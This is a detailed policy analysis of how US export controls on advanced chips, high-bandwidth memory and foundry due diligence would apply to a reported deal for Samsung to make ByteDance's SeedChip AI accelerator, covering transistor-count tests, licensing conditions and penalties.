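ByteDance cannot join. BIS excludes any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or Country Group D:5 because, it said, such companies may face "significant pressure to provide inaccurate information" to foundries to get restricted chips made. The exclusion applies regardless of ByteDance's own conduct. A ByteDance design subsidiary in Singapore would also be ineligible because of its parent.

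Authorised designers are companies that BIS has not yet vetted but provisionally accepts. They must be headquartered in Taiwan or a country in Country Group A:1 or A:5, and must not be located in China or have a Chinese ultimate parent. They also have to give the foundry information about themselves and their chips, which the foundry passes to BIS every quarter. The foundry completes a vetting form with questions such as whether a freight company is the final destination and whether anyone seems to be paying too much. If any answer is yes and the customer can't explain it, the foundry has to investigate further before shipping.

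This provisional status was due to become much harder to keep after 13 April 2026. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026, to give companies more time to apply and BIS more time to process applications. BIS expected the extension to produce 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers. After the deadline, a company that has applied for approval keeps its authorised status for only 180 days from its application. A designer that applied on the last day would keep the status until 29 June 2027.

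The extension did not help ByteDance, which fails the headquarters test anyway. It matters more to the South Korean start-ups that use Samsung's foundry, such as Rebellions and HyperAccel. If BIS is slow to approve them, Samsung will have to rely on transistor counts or apply for licences to ship some of their chips.

### Counting transistors

The EAR do not require anyone to count a chip's actual transistors. The rule uses an approximation for each die:

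approximated transistor count = transistor density of the process × die area

The density is the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre, whether or not the designer uses all that space. The exporter then adds up the transistor counts of the dies in the package, so splitting a processor into several dies does not lower the total if they share a package.

Samsung does not appear to publish the density of its 4 nm process. A common outside estimate is about 137 million transistors per square millimetre, which gives:

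30,000 million ÷ 137 million ≈ 219 mm²

A 4 nm package could therefore contain about 219 square millimetres of logic before reaching the limit. The area would be about 255 square millimetres at 35 billion transistors and 292 at 40 billion. The next table uses similarly rough estimates for Samsung's other processes, so the areas are only a guide.

| Process | Assumed density (million per mm²) | Logic area at 30 billion transistors |
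|---|---|---|
| 14 nm | 33 | 909 mm² |
| 8 nm | 61 | 492 mm² |
| 4 nm | 137 | 219 mm² |
| 2 nm | 230 | 130 mm² |

The transistor limit makes the performance limits harder to meet. A larger die lowers a chip's performance density but raises its transistor count, even if the extra silicon is blank. On the 4 nm estimate, the largest chip that passes the transistor test has an area of 219 square millimetres. With a TPP of 1,600, it would have a performance density of about 7.3, well above the 5.92 at which part a begins. Any 4 nm data-centre chip small enough to pass the transistor test would therefore need a TPP below 1,600, about two-thirds of the H20's, to stay outside 3A090.

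The rules would have allowed more computing power per chip on an older process. At 14 nm, a die of 750 square millimetres has an approximated transistor count of about 25 billion and could have a TPP of just under 2,400 while staying outside 3A090. Baidu's Kunlun, which Samsung made at 14 nm, would have a TPP of 2,080 if its advertised 260 trillion operations per second were 8-bit. A chip like this would have been technically possible for ByteDance, although it would have used far more electricity per calculation than a 4 nm chip.

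HBM4's 4 nm base dies could complicate the transistor count, as they do the performance density. BIS's introduction to the rule does not settle whether they count as part of the package's logic. If they do, a base die measuring 100 square millimetres would add almost 14 billion transistors, and two stacks would use up nearly the whole allowance.

A chip can pass the transistor test and still be restricted. There is reason to doubt BIS's view that a chip below the limit is "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip. Nvidia's H100 has a performance density of about 19.4 (15,832 ÷ 814). A 219-square-millimetre die with the same density would have a TPP of about 4,260 and would clearly fall under part a. Samsung would need a licence if it knew that ByteDance's design performed like this, however few transistors the package contained.

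### What changed in November 2026

Under the November rule, many designers can no longer use the two transistor-based ways to overcome the presumption. According to 이, this applies to any designer that is located in Country Group D:1, D:4 or D:5, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. It also applies to designers in the five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, for which the same rule introduced a licence requirement. These designers can now overcome the presumption only with approved or authorised status.

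If Samsung manufactures a ByteDance design on any modern process, BIS will presume that the chip falls under part a, and none of the listed ways to overcome that presumption will be available. The presumption would apply even to a chip with a TPP of 500 and a die the size of a fingernail. Samsung could still apply for a licence or ask BIS for an advisory opinion, but it could not clear the shipment by itself.

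When Reuters described the SeedChip talks in February 2026, Samsung could have packaged a small, slow version of the chip in South Korea, confirmed its transistor count and shipped it without a licence. ByteDance may have planned its order around that possibility. A successor to the accelerator that disappointed the company would fall under the stricter version of the rule, unless BIS changes it again.

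ByteDance's spending on packaging substrates fits poorly with either version. If the company wants to buy dies and have them packaged in China, Samsung cannot use the transistor count to overcome the presumption, because neither Samsung nor an approved OSAT outside China would package them. Sending ByteDance's dies from South Korea to a packager in Malaysia would now apparently need a licence too.

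Samsung's other Chinese customers may suffer more than ByteDance. Nio's 5 nm autonomous-driving chips and modern mining chips are also advanced logic chips from Chinese designers. If the amendment works as 이 describes, Samsung needs a licence to ship them too, even though car chips are not used in AI data centres.

### When a listed company designs the chip

ByteDance could avoid the presumption by having Broadcom, Qualcomm or MediaTek design its chip. The clearest case is a processor that Qualcomm develops itself and sells to ByteDance. Because Qualcomm is an approved designer, Samsung could manufacture and ship the processor based on Qualcomm's statement of the chip's TPP and performance density, regardless of its transistor count.

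However, custom chips are often a joint effort. ByteDance's engineers might decide how the processor works and write the code that describes its circuits, while Broadcom turns that code into a layout and deals with the foundry. BIS's January 2025 rule added five definitions to the EAR but none for "designer", so it is unclear which company counts as the designer of such a chip.

There is a reasonable argument for treating Broadcom as the designer. A company that produces the layout has to know how many arithmetic units the chip contains and how fast they run, so it can calculate the TPP independently of ByteDance. It also has a lot to lose from a false statement, because BIS can suspend or revoke its listing, which also covers the rest of its business. This would largely solve the problem TSMC had with Sophgo.

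But the argument weakens as the listed company does less of the work. If ByteDance delivered a finished layout and Qualcomm only placed the order with Samsung, ByteDance would be relying on Qualcomm's status. BIS excluded Chinese companies because it did not trust their statements to foundries, and it is unlikely to accept the same statement just because Qualcomm passed it on. The Next Web reported that ByteDance would use Qualcomm to take ByteDance's own design into production, so the question could arise in practice. Samsung would be wise to get BIS's answer in writing before manufacturing such a chip.

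Even a chip that Qualcomm designed alone would have to meet the performance limits. If it fell under part a or b of 3A090, ByteDance's Chinese headquarters would still trigger a licence requirement. An approved designer helps in two situations, by letting a chip outside 3A090 ship under its actual classification and by letting a data-centre chip in part b qualify for the NAC exception again.

How the rule treats a chip depends heavily on who designed it. As an approved designer, Nvidia can vouch for the figures that put its H20 outside parts a and b. If ByteDance designed an identical chip and ordered it from Samsung, BIS would presume that it belonged in part a. BIS would have presumed this even before November, because the die is far too large to pass the transistor test.

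### The AI Diffusion Rule and the missing licence requirement

The foundry rule presumes that a chip falls under part a, but it does not itself require a licence for part a chips. In January 2025 that requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had published the day before the foundry rule and which applied to exports worldwide. After BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it was doubtful whether foundries still needed licences for many of their shipments.

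The danger was a repeat of the Sophgo case through a third country. A company in Malaysia, for example, could order a powerful chip from a foundry and conceal its Chinese owner. A licence requirement based on the owner's headquarters would legally apply, but the foundry would not know it. Under the worldwide requirement, the foundry would have needed a licence, whoever owned the customer, unless it met one of the conditions for avoiding one.

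In 2026, several members of Congress pressed BIS to deal with this. Senators Jim Banks and Andy Kim asked it in June to address custom orders by subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to the Miami Herald. In July, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2026), argued in a letter that BIS had inadvertently removed the licence requirement that made the foundry rule effective. BIS's guidance of 17 June did not address the foundry rule, but Warren pointed out that BIS had first uploaded it under a filename containing "fdd", the usual abbreviation for the foundry due diligence rule, and had later renamed the file.

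In his letter, Moolenaar took the milder view that the rule was still in force but ambiguous. He wrote that, as far as the committee knew, TSMC and other foundries had kept following it. The two letters differ more on the law than on the facts, since neither identified a foundry that had used the gap. Moolenaar asked BIS whether it had found any such case, and no answer appears to be public.

The gap would hardly have helped an open sale to ByteDance, because the licence requirements for China and for Chinese-headquartered companies are older than the AI Diffusion Rule. The presumption also stayed in the control list throughout. Samsung knows that ByteDance is Chinese, so it could not have relied on the confusion a front company might have exploited.

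The November rule replaced the worldwide requirement with requirements for particular destinations. Moolenaar had suggested a separate worldwide requirement for foundries and packagers, but BIS's summary of the rule does not mention one. A front company in a country that needs no licence, such as Japan, may therefore still be able to order chips if it hides its ownership well. The presumption applies in full to ByteDance wherever the chips go.

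### Objections to the rule

BIS presented the foundry rule partly as a way to help industry. Companies commenting on its earlier rules had asked for clearer guidance on how to check a chip's performance, and a transistor limit is much easier to apply than a general duty to watch for anything suspicious. The few foundries that can make these chips also do most of the reporting, so BIS does not have to collect information from hundreds of designers.

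Smaller designers bear much of the burden. 이 reports that small and medium-sized companies without approved status were the main users of the transistor-based ways to overcome the presumption. A start-up in Singapore with no Chinese connections now needs approval from a US committee, or its foundry has to apply for a licence, before it can receive even a modest chip. Six of the 24 approved OSATs are South Korean, and that status is worth less to them if they can no longer use it to clear chips for customers in Southeast Asia.

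The stronger objection is that the rule also covers openly Chinese customers, although BIS designed it for cases in which a foundry does not know what it is making or for whom. If Samsung packaged a ByteDance chip itself, it would know the customer and could test the finished product. A rule aimed only at deception could let Samsung ship the chip if it tested below the performance limits. BIS instead treats the slowest Chinese-designed chip the same as the fastest until it has reviewed the case, which pushes Chinese designers towards domestic foundries.

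BIS had good reason to tighten the transistor test, which was a weak safeguard. A small 4 nm die could pass it with well over twice the lowest TPP at which part a can apply, and a customer could buy hundreds of thousands of such dies. According to 이, the amendment is meant to stop Chinese-funded companies in Southeast Asia from dividing AI processors into chips just below the limit. BIS could have tightened the test by lowering the transistor limit or requiring performance tests, without closing it to every Chinese designer. It is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster.

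## The limits on high-bandwidth memory

The performance limits and the foundry presumption apply to processors. A separate part of the control list, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks that a manufacturer sells without a processor. Samsung makes both processors and HBM, so the legal position of any HBM in a ByteDance deal depends on whether Samsung ships it separately or inside a finished chip.

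### How HBM works

To build HBM, a manufacturer thins several memory dies, stacks them and connects them with through-silicon vias, tiny vertical wires through the silicon. A logic die at the bottom of the stack exchanges data with the processor. Each connection is slower than one in a graphics card's memory, but a stack has at least a thousand of them. Grunewald and Akula (2026), in *High-Bandwidth Memory*, estimate that HBM now accounts for half the production cost of an AI chip.

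The speed limit for a model that writes text can be put more generally than before:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read for each token

Many newer models divide their weights into groups, called experts, and read only a few of them for each token. Suppose such a model has 100 gigabytes of weights and reads 20 gigabytes for each token. An HBM3E stack delivers up to 1,180 gigabytes per second, according to Siemens (2026), so one stack would allow at most 59 tokens per second (1,180 ÷ 20).

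The processor still has to store the other 80 gigabytes. An HBM3E stack holds up to 36 gigabytes, so this model would need at least three stacks. The processor also has to read back intermediate results from earlier in the conversation, so long conversations slow it down further.

### The density limit

In December 2024, BIS added 3A090.c for memory with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2:

memory bandwidth density = gigabytes per second ÷ area in square millimetres

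The area is the footprint of the stack, or of its package if it has its own. BIS chose density because a limit on bandwidth alone would have let designers use more stacks of a smaller size at little extra cost. The entry covers any DRAM above the limit, even if it doesn't follow the industry's HBM standard, so a manufacturer could not avoid the control by inventing a new format.

A stack's bandwidth is the number of data connections times the speed of each, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes. An HBM3 stack has 1,024 connections, each running at 6.4 gigabits per second according to Wevolver, so its bandwidth is 819 gigabytes per second (1,024 × 6.4 ÷ 8). The areas in this table are rough estimates because stacks differ between manufacturers.

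| Generation | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Assumed area (mm²) | Density | Area needed to escape the control (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 256 | 92 | 2.8 | 128 |
| HBM2E | 410 | 110 | 3.7 | 205 |
| HBM3 | 819 | 121 | 6.8 | 410 |
| HBM3E | 1,180 | 121 | 9.8 | 590 |

All four generations are above the limit, and only HBM2 is close to it. Errors in the assumed areas would not change the result for the newer generations, since an HBM3E stack would have to be almost five times as large to fall within the limit. HBM4, at more than 2,000 gigabytes per second, would need an area of over 1,000 square millimetres to do so. BIS wrote in 2024 that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit.

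Samsung would need a licence to send separate HBM stacks to China or to sell them to a ByteDance unit in Finland. Section 742.6 of the EAR has no headquarters condition for HBM, but BIS put one in section 744.23, which applies when a seller knows that HBM is going to a Chinese-headquartered company in another country.

### License Exception HBM

Some older HBM can go to China without an individual licence. The country-wide control begins at a density of 2, but under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*, HBM with a density between 2 and 3.3 can qualify for an exception if the seller meets its other conditions. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, mistakenly gives 3.3 as the point where the control begins.

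CSIS cites an analysis that puts HBM2 below 3.3 and everything newer above it, and US officials told the think tank that they meant to allow HBM2. The table gives the same result, but a stack's speed matters as well as its generation. On the assumed area, an HBM2E stack running at less than 363 gigabytes per second would also be below 3.3.

Samsung can use the exception because it is headquartered in South Korea, which is in Country Group A:5, and has no Chinese parent. ByteDance, as the designer of the finished chip, would have to buy the memory directly from Samsung. Samsung would have to ship the stacks straight to the company that packages them, which could not do the work at a Chinese site that also produces advanced chips.

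The remaining conditions depend on who owns the packaging site:

- **A packager headquartered in the US or an allied country** can send the finished chips to ByteDance itself. It has to confirm in writing that it packaged the memory and shipped it to the designer.
- **Any other packager, including a Chinese one,** has to return the finished chips to Samsung, which counts the stacks inside them before sending them on. If the count is off by more than 1%, Samsung has to stop and find out why. If it can't, it must report the discrepancy to BIS within 60 days.

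For 100,000 chips with four stacks each, 1% would be 4,000 stacks.

In both cases the finished chip must stay within the performance limits of 3A090. Section 740.25 does not ban buyers from using the memory for AI, although CSIS writes that they cannot. A slow inference chip could therefore meet the conditions. Baidu's Kunlun is the kind of product that would fit, since its memory bandwidth of 512 gigabytes per second is exactly what two HBM2 stacks provide.

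The exception would still do little for SeedChip. Four HBM2 stacks deliver 1,024 gigabytes per second, less than a single stack of HBM3E. It is also unclear whether Samsung would make such old memory for a new customer when its production lines are full. The exception covers only the memory, and someone would still have to ship the finished processor to ByteDance. Since November 2026, the foundry presumption has hindered such shipments for any modern chip ByteDance designs.

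A temporary general licence, valid until 31 December 2026, also covers some HBM sent to China to be built into other products. BIS cited consumer electronics as the reason for its looser terms on HBM, so ByteDance could hardly have planned a data-centre chip around the licence.

### HBM inside a finished processor

If Samsung made SeedChip, added the HBM in South Korea and shipped the finished unit, 3A090.c would not apply. A technical note to the entry excludes a package containing both HBM and logic if its "dominant function" is processing. BIS explained that it was concerned about HBM "exported as a stand-alone commodity" and that the controls on the finished product were sufficient once a manufacturer had built the memory in.

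The note expressly keeps HBM under export control when the attached logic serves only as its interface, so the logic die at the bottom of every HBM stack does not make the stack a processor.

The rules for processors therefore determine whether a finished SeedChip would need a licence. Those rules set no limit on memory bandwidth, so in principle Samsung could put the fastest HBM4 beside a processor with a low TPP, as Nvidia did when it paired fast memory with a slowed-down processor in the H20. The foundry presumption applies to such a chip whatever memory it contains.

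This exclusion has already led to abuse. Grunewald and Akula describe reports that several Taiwanese companies loosely attached Samsung HBM to very simple processors in late 2024 and early 2025. The products looked legal, and buyers in China could pull the memory off and use it elsewhere. Because the companies' revenues have returned to normal, the research firm SemiAnalysis believes the practice has stopped.

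BIS could argue that processing was never the dominant function of those products. The case for SeedChip would be much stronger if it were a real accelerator that needed its memory. But Samsung would have reason to ask questions if ByteDance ordered a weak processor with an unusually large amount of HBM, or wanted packaging that made the stacks easy to remove.

### What cheaper memory would cost

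ByteDance could avoid 3A090.c by using ordinary memory. A GDDR7 chip delivers about 112 gigabytes per second from a package of roughly 170 square millimetres, a bandwidth density of about 0.7 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. LPDDR's density is usually lower, and DDR5's is far below both.

The next table applies the earlier example, a model that reads 20 gigabytes per token, to typical memory arrangements around one processor. The figures are illustrative and do not describe SeedChip's design.

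| Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Most tokens per second for one user |
|---|---|---|
| Eight DDR5 modules | 400 | 20 |
| LPDDR5X, 512 connections at 8.5 gigabits per second | 544 | 27 |
| GDDR7, 512 connections at 28 gigabits per second | 1,792 | 90 |
| Four HBM3E stacks | 4,720 | 236 |

Twenty tokens per second is faster than most people read, so even DDR5 might be fast enough for a simple chatbot. That speed would be very slow for a model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, or for an agent that has to finish one step before starting the next.

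GDDR7 comes closest to HBM in speed but holds less. A processor with the 512 connections in the table would normally have between 32 and 96 gigabytes of memory, so ByteDance would have to split the 100-gigabyte model between two to four processors. LPDDR can hold much more and uses little electricity. Qualcomm chose it for the AI200, an inference accelerator with 768 gigabytes of memory per card. SemiAnalysis writes that all the leading accelerators for generative AI use HBM, which shows that designers prefer it when they can get it.

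HBM would also be less useful to a chip slow enough to stay outside 3A090. A processor with a TPP of 1,600 performs 200 trillion 8-bit operations per second. For each 8-bit weight it reads, it performs two operations per conversation. With GDDR7, the chip reads about 1.8 trillion weights per second, so each conversation requires 3.6 trillion operations per second. At about 56 simultaneous conversations (200 ÷ 3.6), the chip is computing at its maximum rate, and faster memory no longer helps. With four HBM3E stacks, it reaches that point at about 21 conversations.

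So on a service running more than 56 conversations per chip, the GDDR7 version could produce as many tokens in total as the HBM version. This calculation assumes a conventional model and leaves out the stored results of each conversation, which the processor has to read separately for every user. In long conversations, reading those results would restore much of HBM's advantage. For short tasks, such as sorting comments or writing captions, ByteDance might lose little by giving up HBM.

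### What ByteDance may have wanted

Reuters' source mentioned memory chip supplies and did not say which kind. US law treats the possibilities very differently:

| Memory in the deal | Position under the memory rules |
|---|---|
| Separate HBM stacks | Licence needed for ByteDance anywhere, unless the stacks are slow enough for License Exception HBM |
| HBM inside a finished SeedChip | 3A090.c does not apply, and the rules for processors decide |
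| DDR5, LPDDR, GDDR or flash | Outside 3A090.c, and normally free of any licence requirement |

Most reports assumed that the memory was HBM. If that is right, ByteDance probably wanted Samsung to deliver it already packaged in the chip, because exporting the stacks separately would have required a licence that BIS normally refuses to Chinese buyers. Samsung's ability to do the packaging itself would then have been a legal advantage as well as a practical one.

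The source could equally have meant ordinary memory, which was also scarce in February. Samsung could have supplied it even if BIS had blocked SeedChip entirely, and the tighter foundry rule of November does not affect it. But ByteDance can also get this kind of memory from the Chinese manufacturer CXMT. CXMT was the fourth-largest DRAM supplier in the second quarter of 2026, with 10% of global revenue, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). A promise of DDR5 from Samsung would have helped ByteDance during a shortage, but perhaps not enough on its own to justify moving a chip design to a different foundry.

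### Samsung's lost Chinese market

Samsung was China's main source of HBM before the control. Reuters, citing one person, reported in August 2024 that China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of that year.

Grunewald and Akula write that the US government signalled the control for nine months, during which Huawei and Baidu stockpiled 6 million Samsung stacks. BIS published the rule on 2 December 2024 but gave companies until 31 December to comply. In that month, Huawei and other Chinese buyers reportedly acquired another 7 million stacks, probably worth more than $1 billion. That is a little over $140 per stack, which suggests that much of the stockpile was older memory. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so the combined 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million processors.

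Those purchases brought Samsung's sales forward, leaving fewer for later. The company told investors in April 2025 that its HBM sales had fallen in the first quarter, partly because of export controls and partly because customers were waiting for an improved HBM3E. It does not appear to have published a figure for its Chinese HBM sales since then.

The loss probably matters much less to Samsung now. It had 33% of global HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, behind SK Hynix with 50%. It could sell all the HBM it made to customers who needed no licence. Meanwhile, Chinese chipmakers have turned to unofficial channels, where Reuters' sources said HBM could cost several times more.

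### How far Chinese manufacturers have got

CXMT is the main Chinese company trying to replace Samsung's HBM. In February 2026 it was making HBM2, a generation that South Korean companies first produced in 2016, and planning to skip a generation. By the autumn it had reached HBM3E, at least on a small scale. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that production had begun in small quantities, while Reuters wrote on 28 October that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected limited production within two months. The two reports may differ only over whether trial batches count as production.

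Only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. At 25%, CXMT would have to start about 2.8 times as many units as SK Hynix for each good one. One of Reuters' sources also said that in tests the memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than SK Hynix's HBM3E. Even so, HBM3 would be a large step up from HBM2, and CXMT's customers may accept a high price because they can't legally buy anything better.

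Grunewald and Akula estimated in February that Chinese manufacturers would make about 7 million HBM "dies" in 2026, enough for some 600,000 AI chips. Their arithmetic works only if "dies" means complete stacks (7 million × 70% ÷ 8 ≈ 610,000). They called the estimate highly uncertain, and it now looks far too high. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) found in late November that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the manufacturer, so outsiders may be missing some production. According to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*, CXMT may begin mass production in 2027.

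The shortage also affects ByteDance through its Chinese suppliers. Reuters reported in September that Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar had raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50% as memory costs made it harder to increase production. ByteDance has been buying from Iluvatar. In a year or two, ByteDance might be able to combine a Samsung-made processor die with CXMT's memory in a Chinese packaging plant. 3A090.c would then no longer apply, but the die would still fall under the foundry presumption.

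### Pressure to change the rule

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials wanted the United States to ease the HBM control as part of a trade deal. BIS does not appear to have changed either density limit since. Its November 2026 rule on data centres leaves HBM out of the new licence requirement for computing power, according to Morrison Foerster, but this doesn't loosen the older requirements for selling the stacks.

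BIS has been more willing to let HBM into China inside American processors. Its January 2026 licensing policy sets a bandwidth limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second. The law firm Pillsbury explains that this limit applies to the total bandwidth between the processor and its memory. Five HBM3E stacks at 1,180 gigabytes per second each would stay within the limit at 5,900, but a sixth would bring the total to 7,080.

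Grunewald and Akula see a logic in licensing an H200 with its HBM while refusing the same memory on its own, because an H200 takes sales away from Huawei, whereas separate stacks would help Huawei build a competitor. SeedChip fits awkwardly into this policy because ByteDance would not be strengthening a Chinese factory, but it would be using Samsung's HBM to replace chips it might otherwise buy from Nvidia.

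Grunewald and Akula propose tightening the controls by putting CXMT on the Entity List and restricting equipment for hybrid bonding, a way of joining dies directly that should allow taller and faster stacks. They also want BIS to warn packagers about products with easily removable HBM and Congress to reward people who report smuggling. The equipment proposals would probably have the most effect over time, since CXMT relies on foreign machines and may have bought only enough for production through 2026 or 2027, but they would need help from Japan and the Netherlands. Japan has resisted stricter treatment of CXMT because the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron earns about 45% of its revenue in China.

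## Licences, and what a violation would cost Samsung

BIS can license a shipment of chips that exceed every limit in 3A090. Between December 2025 and May 2026, it approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of American AI processors to Chinese companies. Under the current policy, a slower chip from Samsung is harder to license than Nvidia's H200, because BIS designed the policy for chips that American companies already sell in the United States.

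### The rule of 15 January 2026

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved some applications to send advanced AI chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must stay below limits on total processing performance (TPP) and total memory bandwidth. BIS named two chips that do, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
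|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 |
| Limit | below 21,000 | below 6,500 |

The MI325X falls just under the TPP limit, so BIS may have chosen that limit with the chip in mind. SeedChip could probably meet both limits too, unless ByteDance has designed something faster than an H200, but the other conditions would be harder to meet.

| Condition | What the exporter has to show | SeedChip made in South Korea |
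|---|---|---|
| Route | The chips leave from the United States for a user in China or Macau | Not met |
| US availability | The product was on sale in the United States when the rule appeared | Not met |
| Volume | Shipments to China and Macau are at most half of shipments to US customers | Not met |
| US supply | No delays for US customers and no diversion of foundry capacity they would use | Doubtful |
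| Testing | An independent American laboratory has checked the chips in the United States | Possible, with a detour |
| Customer | No military use, secure premises and screening of remote users | Possible, but awkward for a cloud company |

### Why SeedChip does not fit

The easier policy covers only exports from the United States. BIS kept the presumption of denial for reexports, which would include a delivery from South Korea to China.

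Samsung could try sending the chips through the United States. Nvidia has to do something similar with the H200, which TSMC makes in Taiwan but which must be tested in the United States. The laboratory can test a sample from each batch, so testing need not take long. But Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the new policy coincided with higher US tariffs on chips with the same performance thresholds, so this route would probably add a tariff to the price.

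A detour would not solve the problem of American sales:

permitted shipments to China and Macau ≤ 0.5 × shipments to US customers

ByteDance designed SeedChip for its own data centres. With no US customers for it, the number of chips ByteDance may receive in China is zero. To receive 100,000 there, it would first have to sell 200,000 to American customers, and to receive 350,000 it would have to sell 700,000. The sales must come first because BIS counts shipments from the product's American launch up to the date of the application. The limit applies to total TPP rather than the number of chips, but for a single product the result is the same.

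The availability condition may be weaker than it looks, because BIS included it in the summary of the rule but not among the certifications that applicants must provide. A lawyer could argue that a product launched later in 2026 also qualifies if it sells well enough in the United States. That argument might help a company such as Qualcomm, but it would not help with a chip whose only user is Chinese.

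Samsung would also have to show that work for ByteDance took no foundry capacity from American customers. It could have made that case in February, when its advanced lines had some spare capacity. Those lines have been full since the second quarter, and Nvidia is among the customers for the 4 nm process. Even for a small order of a few thousand wafers, Samsung would have to explain which customer would otherwise have used them.

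The customer conditions would apply to ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine. If ByteDance rented out SeedChips, Samsung would need a list of the intended remote users in China and seven other countries, including Russia and Iran. A cloud provider with thousands of small customers would struggle to keep that list complete. ByteDance could avoid most of this by using the chips only for its own products.

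BIS could in principle still approve an application that misses these conditions, because a presumption of denial is not a ban. It does not appear to have announced any licence for a foreign foundry to make an advanced AI chip designed by a Chinese company, and the November 2026 rule doesn't seem to have made such a licence more likely. BIS promised case-by-case review under the new data-centre control, but a sale to ByteDance would also need a licence under the older requirements, which still carry a presumption of denial.

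### Would production in Texas help?

If Samsung made and packaged SeedChip in Texas, the chips would ship from the United States and the testing would be simple to arrange, but the zero in the volume formula would not change. Samsung would also find it harder to argue that it was not diverting capacity, because it has promised much of its new Taylor plant to Tesla.

Taylor is also due to start making Tesla's chips in 2027, too late for ByteDance's reported plans for 2026. Samsung's older plant in Austin makes less advanced chips, so a ByteDance chip made there would have to be slower or use more power.

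Production in Texas would give the US government more authority over the chip, because all goods made in the United States are subject to the EAR, while a slow processor made in South Korea might not be. Most slow chips can still go to China without a licence, but the foundry presumption would apply to ByteDance's design in Texas just as it does in South Korea.

Samsung may eventually have much more chipmaking capacity in the US. In a December speech, Michael Jones, a senior vice president at its US subsidiary, said the company has sites there for 11 fabs (Lee, 2026, *Samsung Electronics says it has sites for 11 semiconductor fabs in US*). A site is far from being a working factory, so for now the plans mainly give Samsung another reason to avoid a dispute with the US government.

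### How the policy has worked for the H200

Nvidia and AMD applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved about 879,000, or 26%. BIS normally keeps licensing data confidential, but Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released this data on 19 November. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) describes the release as the most detailed ever under the export control law.

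The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to China's military. Any chips approved for ByteDance would be among the remaining 607,000. According to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026), the US allowed each company up to 100,000 H200s. Tencent's 150,000 is higher, perhaps because the committee's figures also include AMD chips.

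In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that more Chinese buyers had licences but that deliveries of these chips were still negligible. By then, a large part of the obstacle was the Chinese government, which had been blocking imports. In August it began to allow some under its own import licences, which it also grants case by case.

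ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s that summer, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). ByteDance got its chips despite the earlier disagreement over Nvidia's duty to vet its customers. No later figure for ByteDance seems to be public.

Most of each company's allowance has to stay outside mainland China. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that those chips are supposed to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run them. If that is right, ByteDance can make little use of most of its American licences. Chinese processors had taken much of the market in the meantime, which suited the Chinese government because it wants the country's companies to buy domestic chips.

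The 10,000 H200s in this small delivery have a combined TPP of about 158 million. ByteDance would need about 99,000 SeedChips to match that if each had a TPP just below 1,600, the lowest figure at which 3A090 can apply. This is almost exactly the minimum production reported for 2026. The US government has therefore already let ByteDance buy about as much computing power as 100,000 SeedChips with that TPP would have provided.

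It is unclear whether China would treat SeedChip more favourably than the H200. A Chinese company would have designed it, which fits the government's aim of self-sufficiency, but it would be made in South Korea instead of at a Chinese foundry.

### Who decides in Washington

Case-by-case review gives officials a lot of discretion, and in 2026 they did not all agree on how to use it. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, pressed staff to approve H200 sales to China faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

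Yet the November rule tightened controls on Chinese companies. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) called it the first policy response to the scandal around Jensen Huang, who had by then left as Nvidia's chief executive. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely credit others with writing their rules, so the wording suggests that BIS had lost some control over chip policy or wanted to distance itself from the result.

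Even if BIS is sympathetic to Samsung, that might not be enough. Other agencies also review licence applications, and after Mast's release any applicant has to expect Congress to publish the details.

### Fines and other penalties

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 sets the penalties for shipping without a required licence. In a civil case, the maximum for each violation is:

$300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or 2 × the value of the transaction, whichever is greater

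BIS doesn't have to prove that Samsung meant to break the law, so the company could be liable even if it had honestly misjudged SeedChip's performance. For each wilful violation, a court can add a criminal fine of up to $1 million and sentence individuals to up to 20 years in prison.

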